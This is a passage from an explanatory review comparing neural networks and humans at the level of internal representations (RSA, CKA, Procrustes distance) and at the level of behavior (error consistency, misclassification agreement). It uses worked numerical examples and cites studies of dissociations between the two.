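# When models match human representations but not human behavior, and the reverse

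## What is compared when a model is called human-like

Researchers call an artificial neural network human-like when it resembles people in some measured respect. Some compare activity inside the network with activity in a brain, while others compare the answers that networks and people give to the same questions. A network can score well on one comparison and badly on the other, so the label means little unless the reader knows which comparison was made.

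A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs suit the task. Most comparisons with people concern image classification, in which the network names the main object in a photograph. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists make these comparisons because a network that worked as people do would give them a testable model of human vision. Engineers make them to find out whether a network will fail where a person would not.

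Such agreement is usually called alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a review that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system acts in line with human values or intentions. The two meanings are separate, since a network can group photographs of animals as people do without having human values.

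### One photograph, from pixels to answer

When a vision network processes a photograph of a wolf standing in snow, its input is a grid of numbers that give the color of each pixel. The first layer turns this grid into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and so on. Each layer's list is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer, and the numbers in it are called activations. Researchers can record all of them, but they often use the activations from the last layer before the output, as Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) mostly did when they compared 19 vision models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*.

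The readout then turns the representation into a decision. In a standard classifier, it computes a weighted sum of the activations for each category on a fixed list and converts these sums into probabilities, such as 0.55 for wolf, 0.40 for husky, and a little for everything else. The category with the highest probability is the decision. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the whole list of probabilities a soft prediction and the winning category a hard prediction. Finally, someone checks the decision against the photograph's label and records it as right or wrong.

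Each of these steps discards information. A representation may contain thousands of numbers. The soft prediction has one number per category, or 1,000 for a network trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The hard prediction is a single name, and the final record is a yes or a no. Two systems can therefore have identical final records even when their representations have very little in common.

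In a person, the same photograph triggers activity in the retina and then in the visual areas of the brain, and no instrument records all of it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, with much finer timing. Experimenters cannot inspect a person's readout directly, so they record its result, such as a key press, a spoken name, or the time the person took. A single answer also doesn't include a list of probabilities, so researchers approximate one by asking many people, or the same person many times. A network and a person yield data of the same form only from the decision onward, first as the name of a category and then as a record of right or wrong.

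Sucholutsky and colleagues break any comparison of representations into five components that the researcher controls. These are the data shown to both systems, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings (any further processing of the measurements, such as reducing thousands of channels to a few dimensions), and the alignment function, which turns the result into one score. Their worked example is a 2008 study in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to macaques and to people. The measurements were electrode recordings for the monkeys and fMRI for the people, both from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Although the species and instruments differed, the two sets of responses had a similar structure.

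A change in any of the five can change the score. The choice of pictures is easy to overlook. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture go together, so a network that relies on texture may look much like a person who relies on shape. The purpose of the comparison also matters. Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish between measuring agreement, bridging (finding a common space for two systems' representations), and increasing agreement by altering one of the systems.

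### The models

Several types of network recur in this research. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are defined by their architecture, and self-supervised networks by their training. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and its later layers to combinations of them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, recomputes the numbers for every patch using those of all the others. A self-supervised network, which can have either architecture, learns from images without human labels, for instance by learning to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same photograph. Researchers have to add a readout before it can classify anything.

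A contrastive image-text model, such as CLIP, learns from pictures paired with captions. Training moves a picture's representation toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The model can then classify a picture by finding the category name whose representation is nearest to the picture's. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question, and its readout is a text answer, so the same model can name an object or rate how alike two objects are, depending on the question. Many developers of leading models do not release the weights, and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) points out that outside researchers can then study only the models' behavior.

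### Comparing two representations

Representations are harder to compare than answers because a network's unit number 212 has no counterpart in a brain, or even in another network with the same number of units. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the relations among the items instead of the activity itself. The method, RSA for short, has three steps.

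1. Show both systems the same *n* images and record each system's response to each image. For a network the response is a list of activations, and for a brain it may be a pattern across voxels.
2. Within each system separately, compute how much the responses to every pair of images differ. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which gives 0 for a perfect correlation, 1 for none and 2 for exactly opposite patterns. The results fill an *n*-by-*n* table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
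3. Correlate the two tables. Each has zeros on its diagonal and the same values above it as below, so only the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs count. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the two tables put the pairs in the same order.

Reis and La Cava give an example with three items, where one would expect "bicycle" to lie closer to "unicycle" than to "giraffe". Suppose the distances in a network are 0.2 between bicycle and unicycle, 0.9 between unicycle and giraffe, and 1.0 between bicycle and giraffe, while the corresponding distances in a brain region are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the brain region separates the giraffe from the other two far less sharply. Three items are too few to prove anything, but a hundred images give 4,950 pairs, and a high correlation across that many is unlikely to arise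 by chance.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table as showing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down. Researchers call this pattern of distances the geometry of the representation.

Three other measures are nearly as common. Let X and Y be the two systems' activation tables, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted.

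Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also starts from a table of relations between images. It uses inner products (multiply two patterns unit by unit and add up the results) and compares the actual values in the two tables, where RSA with a rank correlation keeps only their order:

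CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or evenly enlarging a whole arrangement does not change the score, but stretching the arrangement in one direction generally does.

Procrustes distance compares two clouds of points directly. It rotates and reflects one cloud to lie as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains, which is the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Researchers often scale both clouds to the same overall size first. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a distance in the strict mathematical sense, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The usual forms of RSA and CKA don't guarantee this.

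Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience, is the most permissive of the four. Researchers fit weighted sums of one system's activations to predict each unit or voxel of the other, then test the predictions on images left out of the fit. The score depends on which system is used to predict the other, because a rich representation may predict a poor one well even if the poor one predicts it badly.

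Sucholutsky and colleagues give an example in which two measures of similarity disagree sharply. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the opposite. Regression rates the two as identical, since each contains everything needed to reconstruct the other. RSA rates them as very dissimilar, since A dominates the distances in one and B in the other. Both results are valid, because regression tests whether the systems contain the same information, while RSA tests whether that information is equally prominent in each. A claim that a model has "human-like representations" could mean either.

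### Judgments of similarity

Researchers can also ask people directly how similar things are. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a giraffe, a bicycle and a unicycle, a person who picks the giraffe is judging the bicycle and unicycle to be the most similar pair. The third object provides context, and by varying it researchers can estimate how similar two objects seem across many contexts.

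The largest collection of such choices is part of THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with 26,107 photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people recruited online, together with fMRI and MEG recordings from a few volunteers. Covering every possible trio of objects would take 1.06 billion judgments, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that describes each object by its position on 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as how colorful or how animal-related the object is. These positions also predict choices that were not used to fit the model.

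It predicts about 64% of them correctly, where guessing would give 33%. The team estimates that disagreement between people limits any single set of predictions to about 68%, so a model's score on the task should be compared with this human ceiling rather than with 100%. People are much more consistent with themselves than with each other. They gave the same answer about 86% of the time when they saw the same trio again, although the repeat came only 16 to 20 trios later and some participants may have remembered their answer.

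Authors disagree about whether these similarity judgments count as behavior or as evidence of representation. Hebart and colleagues list them as a behavioral data set. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, which uses the same data, treats the dimensions derived from them as an account of how people mentally represent objects. This second usage is defensible. Psychologists have long inferred representations from similarity judgments, since they had little other evidence, and *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* cites studies of several senses that found that stimuli people experience as similar evoke similar patterns of brain activity. RSA makes the distinction harder to draw, because researchers can build a dissimilarity matrix from judgments, or from how often people confuse two items, as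 easily as from voxels.

Still, a similarity judgment is a response. The person has to decide what "least alike" means, perhaps weighing color against use, and that decision is a readout like any other. From here on, "representation" therefore means only activations or brain activity, and similarity judgments count as behavior. Many studies compare a network's activations directly with human judgments. These count as evidence of judgment-level agreement, because the human data are responses and the activations are used to infer which object the network would have picked.

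### Four levels of agreement

With the terms fixed this way, a network and a person can agree or disagree at four levels.

| Level | What researchers compare | What agreement looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Distances between items in activations and in brain activity | Both systems place wolves near huskies and far from trucks |
| Similarity judgments | Comparisons or ratings of items | Both pick the giraffe as the odd one out |
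| Category choices | The categories given as answers, including typical confusions | Both call about a tenth of the wolves huskies |
| Single errors | Right or wrong, item by item | Both fail on the same photographs of wolves |

Two systems can confuse the same categories at the same rates without making errors on the same images. For example, a network and a person might each mistake 10 of 100 wolves for huskies, but have no misclassified photographs in common. They can also both misclassify the same photograph but give different answers, such as "husky" and "fox". Researchers measure the item-by-item overlap with error consistency (κ), which corrects for the overlap that the two systems' accuracies would produce by chance.

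A dissociation is agreement at one level without agreement at another, and two kinds matter most. In one, the representations are alike but the decisions differ. For example, two cooks might agree entirely on how similar various foods are, with the tomato closer to the red pepper than to the plum, yet one classifies the tomato as a fruit and the other as a vegetable. They share an arrangement of the foods but put the boundary between categories in different places, and in a network the readout sets that boundary.

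In the other dissociation, the decisions are alike but the representations differ. Suppose two shop assistants sort lemons from limes, one by color and the other by shape. Their piles match until they have to sort a green, unripe lemon. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may likewise agree on a set of inputs merely because the inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out the differences.

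## Why similar representations can produce different decisions, and different ones the same

Both kinds of dissociation can occur in a representation of only two numbers. Suppose a network produces these activations for four items, and two readouts turn them into answers. One readout outputs "yes" when the first number is positive, and the other does so when the second number is positive.

| Item | First number | Second number | Readout of the first | Readout of the second |
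|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | yes | no |
| C | −10 | 1 | no | yes |
| D | −10 | −1 | no | no |

The readouts agree on A and D and disagree on B and C, which is no more agreement than random guessing would produce. But both readouts use the same activations, so the two systems would be identical by RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and linear predictivity.

We get the reverse case by multiplying the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10, which moves A from (10, 1) to (1, 10). The readouts can undo this change by giving the first number a weight of 10 instead of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1. Every output then stays the same, even though the distances between the items have changed.

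| Pairs | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 4 | 400 |
| A–C and B–D | 400 | 4 |
| A–D and B–C | 404 | 404 |

A's nearest neighbor has changed from B to C. Across the six pairs, the old and new squared distances have a correlation of about −0.48. Their rank correlation is +0.5, because A–D and B–C are the most distant pairs in both tables. With so few pairs, neither figure means much by itself, but both are far from the correlation of 1 that one might expect from two systems with identical outputs.

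### Which solutions fix the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, whose units compute only weighted sums. Such a network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get its representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get its output, W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the representation becomes QW₁x, but the output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which still equals W₂W₁x.

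Replacing W₁ with QW₁ changes the similarity matrix unless Q only rotates or reflects the representation. If the columns of X are the inputs, the inner products between their representations go from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X, and a rotation or reflection leaves them unchanged because QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. In the four-item example, Q is diag(0.1, 10), which shrinks one direction and stretches the other, so the similarity matrix changes.

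A linear network is a poor model of vision, but one can write down every setting of its weights that reaches the lowest possible training error. Braun and colleagues did this and distinguished four classes of solution.

| Class | Extra condition | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Nearly free |
| Least-squares | Smallest ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
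| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

The least-squares condition constrains only the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change, so it barely constrains the representation. The two minimum-norm conditions penalize each stage separately. Under either of them, a network whose only task was to output the second number in the four-item example would drop the first number from its representation, because keeping it would increase the norm without helping to produce the output.

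To show how much hidden representations can vary in the free classes, the researchers trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy of living and nonliving things. They found weights that gave the right outputs even though the table of hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items close together in the hierarchy had similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the representations reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. Each of these two solutions has a fixed similarity matrix, but the two matrices can differ even when the networks compute the same function.

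Networks with the same similarity matrix can also make different decisions. Suppose someone trains a second network on the same images but swaps the labels "wolf" and "husky". The second network will label every wolf a husky. Under either minimum-norm condition, its similarity matrix will still be the same as the first network's, because swapping two outputs changes only the readout.

The two readouts of the four items behave differently, which is consistent with a theorem in Almudévar and Ortega (2026), *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The paper counts two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and as functionally similar if ideal readouts could extract the same information about the task from both. The theorem is therefore about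 what a readout could do with a representation, not what it actually does. The rescaled items count as equivalent to the originals under the first definition, since multiplying by Q loses no information. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can support the same task while discarding different irrelevant details.

### What noise and generalization select for

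If so many representations work equally well, why would a network or a brain have one that reflects its task? Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures and found that only one constrains the representation.

Input noise passes through the whole network, so the extra error it causes is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². Every least-squares solution keeps this error equally small, whatever its representation. Similarly, among the solutions that are optimal on the training data, those that generalize best to a second data set share only a condition on the product W₂W₁. The representations of the training items in these networks therefore carry no information about how well the network will do on the second set.

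When the noise is in the weights instead, an error in W₁ reaches the output multiplied by W₂, and an error in W₂ reaches it multiplied by the activations, so a robust network has to keep both small. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions do this best. In the rescaled items, for example, the first number has a weight of 10 in the readout, so an error of 0.1 in that number shifts the output by 1, compared with 0.1 before rescaling.

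Connections in a brain fluctuate constantly, and Braun and colleagues suggest that a need to tolerate this could explain why different systems develop similar representations. They present this need as a bias that some systems have, which would require evidence in each case. In their simulations, RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution changed unpredictably as the weights drifted, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the class of solution than on whether the functions matched.

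### Networks with nonlinear units

Networks used in practice have nonlinear units. The simplest is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Nobody has a full list of the solutions for such networks, so Braun and colleagues started from trained ones and altered them. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and its similarity matrix clearly showed the ten digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image.

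That test preserves the decisions but not necessarily the output values behind them. Other alterations preserve both. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, add units with no outgoing weights, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. None of these raised the test error when noise was close to zero. With noise in the weights, all three kinds of altered network deteriorated faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. With noise in the input, only a fourth alteration did harm, by changing how the network treated input directions absent from the training images. These results are close to those in the linear theory.

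Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, turned these alterations into a general account for networks with one hidden layer. Their example is XOR, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two ReLU units are enough to solve it, and training from random starting weights led to six solutions in two families. Similarity matrices from one family were nearly uncorrelated with those from the other. The families solve XOR with different functions, which agree on the four XOR inputs and differ elsewhere, but a mismatch between matrices doesn't require different functions. After adding units, the researchers could make networks with exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and networks with different functions have highly correlated ones.

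A unit with no outgoing weight has no effect on the output but still counts toward the distances between items. Scaling up its activations can make it dominate the similarity matrix. With enough such units, the range of possible scores no longer depends on what the network computes. For 100 images, a ReLU network with 4,949 units beyond the minimum can reach a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any chosen similarity matrix, including one from a brain scan. This holds if each image has at least 99 pixel values, barring special coincidences among the images.

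As in the linear case, choosing the solutions with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm solutions) can make the similarity matrix unique. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which all minimum-norm solutions have the same matrix, whatever the number of units, and all six XOR solutions meet these conditions. Each feature then affects the matrix according to its contribution to the output.

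### Large features that hide small ones

In the four-item example, the first number accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations, so the distances between items mostly reflect it. If we delete the second number, linear CKA between the original representation and what remains is still 0.99995, but the readout of the second number has lost all the information it used.

Something similar can happen in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. They computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activity in the last layer before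 the output, so both features had the same role from that layer on. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up about the consequences for neuroscience.

The hard feature still mattered despite its small share. By shifting the activations along its direction, the researchers could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature for every item without changing any answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy feature. They also simplified the representation by keeping only its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With two components, the network's answers about the easy feature were still all correct, but its answers about the hard feature were at chance until the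 researchers kept at least four.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave misleading results on networks trained to compute an easy feature, a hard feature, or both. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features.

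Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features. The other cause is that a complicated feature can be computed in several ways. To compute XOR, one network may detect that at least one input is on and exclude the case where both are, while another detects "first but not second" and "second but not first". The two networks give the same answers, but their intermediate activations differ, which makes their representations less similar.

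The bias toward easy features isn't universal. When the researchers trained image networks to report the color, texture and shape of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented color most strongly, as expected, since color can be read from any pixel of the object. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned color first. With several objects in the image, both types favored color and texture. One therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favors the same features.

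These results also complicate the use of a human ceiling, which is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Two people may compute the same difficult feature in different ways, and the activity they share would then overrepresent easy features. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without computing the difficult features. Lampinen and colleagues observed a version of this in artificial networks, where a network trained on easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. It is unknown whether brains have the same bias.

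Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, using data from five studies. During this process, they checked whether a simple classifier could recover the same information from the noise as from the recordings. In one of the studies, monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots, and the classifier had to tell which. For that data set, the optimized noise reached CKA scores near 1 but still contained less information about the task than the recordings did. High scores under some forms of linear regression also didn't guarantee that the noise contained as much task information as the recordings.

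A score's meaning also depended on the data. Angular Procrustes is a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 means identical. In one data set, the task information was largely present at a score of 0.5, while another required 0.8.

CKA is less sensitive than Procrustes distance to the loss of a low-variance component. Replacing one principal component of the data with noise lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the *square* of that component's variance, but lowers normalized Bures similarity, a close relative of Procrustes distance, in proportion to the variance itself. A component with a hundredth of the variance of the largest one therefore counts for a ten-thousandth as much in CKA and a hundredth as much in the other measure. Deleting the second number from the four items lowers CKA by 0.00005 and the angular Procrustes score by about 0.06. The larger drop is easier to notice,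 but it is still small given that one of the readouts has lost everything it needs. Lampinen and colleagues point out that weighting every component equally would not fix this, since many of the small ones are noise.

### The same geometry from different features

The systems in the cases above share a large feature and differ in a small one. Two systems can also have similar geometries without sharing any feature, if their features happen to arrange the images in the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents only how shiny objects are and another that represents only their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both. The two systems would get a high RSA score on a set of such objects.

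Dujmović and colleagues tested this by training one image network on ordinary photographs from ten categories and others on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each. The pixel's position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel learned to rely on it entirely, classifying images perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was absent.

The researchers varied where they placed the pixels. In one condition, categories far apart in the ordinary network's representation also had pixels far apart in the image. The RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. When the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's geometry, the score was much lower. It was also low in every condition on images without the pixel.

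The same trick worked with brain data when the researchers replaced the pixel with a small patch. A network that ignored the objects entirely matched recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex as well as a network trained normally on photographs. The researchers had to use the monkeys' data to decide where to put the patches, so in a final experiment they placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, the pixels for animate things were near each other, and those for faces were nearer still. The resulting network matched human inferotemporal cortex as well as an ordinary network did.

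That last result matters most for interpreting published scores. Since shape, texture and color tend to go together in photographs, any feature that follows the category hierarchy could produce a respectable RSA score. Dujmović and colleagues note that their experiments do not show that this has happened in existing studies. Showing that would require identifying the feature responsible.

### Possible and typical dissociations

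Much of this evidence comes from systems built to make a point. Training a digit classifier in the usual way would not produce an elephant, and the optimized noise of Cloos and colleagues doesn't perform any task. Such cases show that a dissociation is possible, meaning that nothing in the measure or the architecture rules it out. Someone choosing between two real models needs to know which dissociations are typical, meaning that ordinary training tends to produce them, and these cases are little evidence of that.

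Trained networks probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible solutions. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a few examples at a time. It often ends at solutions with small weights even when the training objective doesn't reward them, particularly if the weights start small, and the minimum-norm results suggest that these solutions have orderly representations. The digit network had a sensible similarity matrix before Braun and colleagues altered it.

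One can prove stronger results for linear networks. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) examines the conjecture that different networks converge on a common representation. It shows that stochastic gradient descent finds only aligned solutions for one kind of deep linear network, although almost all of the best solutions are unaligned with each other. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) presents a similar theorem, that two deep linear networks end up with perfectly aligned layers if training takes both to the lowest possible error. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width and learn from differently transformed versions of the same data.

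This is a strong reply to any argument that moves directly from "could differ" to "probably differ". However, the theorems cover only linear networks that learn by the same rule, and people do not learn to see by stochastic gradient descent on labeled photographs. Another version of the reply is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must converge. Theiss and colleagues doubt this because in practice developers use larger networks for harder tasks, and the extra units make more solutions possible again.

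In many species, neurons' responses to the same stimulus drift over time while behavior stays stable. Braun and colleagues cite this as an example of function without a fixed representation. But the drift may amount to a rotation, which preserves the distances between stimuli, so drift alone doesn't show that the geometry changes.

The findings of Lampinen and colleagues deserve more weight here than the constructed cases because nobody adjusted the networks to produce a mismatch. Ordinary training by gradient descent gave most of the representation to the easy feature, and RSA then rated the wrong networks as most similar. This dissociation was typical in the setting they studied, but the networks were small and the tasks artificial, so we can't infer how often it happens in large vision models.

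If all networks represent the easy features strongly, their representations will look alike even if the networks differ in the features that settle difficult cases. Lampinen and colleagues mention this as one explanation for the agreement that researchers often find between models and brains. The more hopeful explanation is that efficient learning favors certain representations. A high similarity score is consistent with both. The two can be told apart using images where the easy features no longer point to the right answer, such as those Dujmović and colleagues made by removing the pixel.

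## Measuring whether people and models fail on the same items

A person and a model with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different photographs, so accuracy can't show whether they did the task the same way. Accuracy is least informative when both are nearly perfect, because their scores hardly differ.

The psychologist David Green argued in 1964 that theories of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not only their average responses. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this idea to neural networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced error consistency.

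### Correcting for chance

Error consistency requires only a record of two systems' right and wrong answers on the same images. For example, a person might get 80 of 100 images right and a model 90.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They are both right or both wrong on 82 images, an observed overlap of 0.82. That sounds high, but two systems that are usually right will usually be right together. If their errors were independent, systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The overlap expected by chance is the sum:

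chance = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Cohen's κ, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between two raters, divides the overlap beyond chance by the room that chance leaves:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A κ of 1 means the two records are identical, 0 means they overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means the systems tend to fail on different images. Here the person and the model share six errors, compared with two expected by chance.

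### The limit that accuracy sets

In this example κ could not have been 1. The person made 20 errors and the model made 10, so their records must differ on at least ten images. In general, the overlap can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.9 here, so κ can't exceed (0.9 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62. κ would reach this limit if the person had missed every image the model missed.

The limit changes with the model's accuracy. For a person who is right 80% of the time, it is as follows.

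| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Ranking models by κ alone is therefore risky. A model with 95% accuracy that shares all its errors with the person scores 0.35, the same as a model with 80% accuracy that shares about half of its errors. One could divide each κ by its limit, which gives 0.5 in the worked example. But for a model with 99% accuracy on 100 images, the result would depend on a single error.

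Some published comparisons involve much larger gaps in accuracy. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analyzed, ten people averaged 87% on line drawings, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, got 14%. For two systems with those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.05, so a κ near zero on these drawings is almost no evidence about the network's strategy.

### Which wrong answer

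κ also ignores which wrong answer each system gave. If a person calls a bear a cat and a model calls it a book, both are wrong, and the image counts toward their agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may have little in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding. The paper proposes two measures that take the wrong answers into account.

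Misclassification agreement is Cohen's κ applied to the labels, using only the images that both systems got wrong. In the worked example there are six. Suppose they all show bears, and the person and the model labeled them like this:

| | Model: dog | Model: cat |
|---|---|---|
| Person: dog | 2 | 1 |
| Person: cat | 1 | 2 |

They chose the same label for four of the six images, a proportion of 0.67. Each used "dog" half the time and "cat" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.33. A second model that missed the same images but labeled all six bears "book" would have the same error consistency of 0.31 and a misclassification agreement of 0.

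Class-level error similarity compares the two systems' habits instead of their answers to particular images. For each true category, one counts the wrong labels that each system gave, including those for images the other system got right, and converts the counts to proportions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two sets of proportions, P and Q, are. If M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

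½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the systems have no wrong label in common. The divergences for all categories go into a weighted average D, in which each category's weight is its share of the two systems' errors. The similarity score is 1 / (1 + D).

Suppose the person's 20 errors were on 12 bears and 8 trucks, and the model's 10 errors on 6 bears and 4 trucks. Both systems called half of their misclassified bears dogs and the other half cats, so the divergence for bears is 0. The person called the trucks cars and the model called them boats, so the divergence for trucks is 1. Bears account for 18 of the 30 errors and trucks for 12, which gives D = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and a similarity of 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71. (The published version first adds half a count to every label, which makes the proportions less extreme when a category has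 few errors.)

Researchers can compute class-level similarity even if the two systems saw different images, so they can use old studies that reported only how often each category was mistaken for each of the others. But two systems can get a perfect similarity score without ever failing on the same image.

Xu and colleagues computed error consistency and misclassification agreement for many pairs of systems on distorted photographs, and a good number of pairs scored high on one measure and low on the other. Pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted images, which both systems often got wrong. The opposite pattern came mostly from pairs with high accuracy. These pairs share few errors, so their misclassification agreement depends on a handful of images.

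### How many images a comparison needs

A κ from 100 images is a rough estimate. In the worked example, κ would have been 0.38 instead of 0.31 if one more of the model's ten errors had fallen on an image that the person also missed. Researchers often reported κ without a confidence interval until Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed how to compute one by bootstrapping. This involves randomly drawing as many images as there were in the experiment, with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. κ is then recalculated, and the process is repeated thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the worked example, it is roughly 0.1 to 0.5. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, it would be roughly 0.23 to 0.38.

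Bootstrapping needs data, so for planning experiments Klein and colleagues built a simple model of how two records come to agree. The second system copies the first system's outcome (right or wrong) on some fraction of the images and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two accuracies are equal, κ is exactly the fraction copied. Otherwise κ is that fraction multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracies:

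κ = copied fraction × (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − chance)

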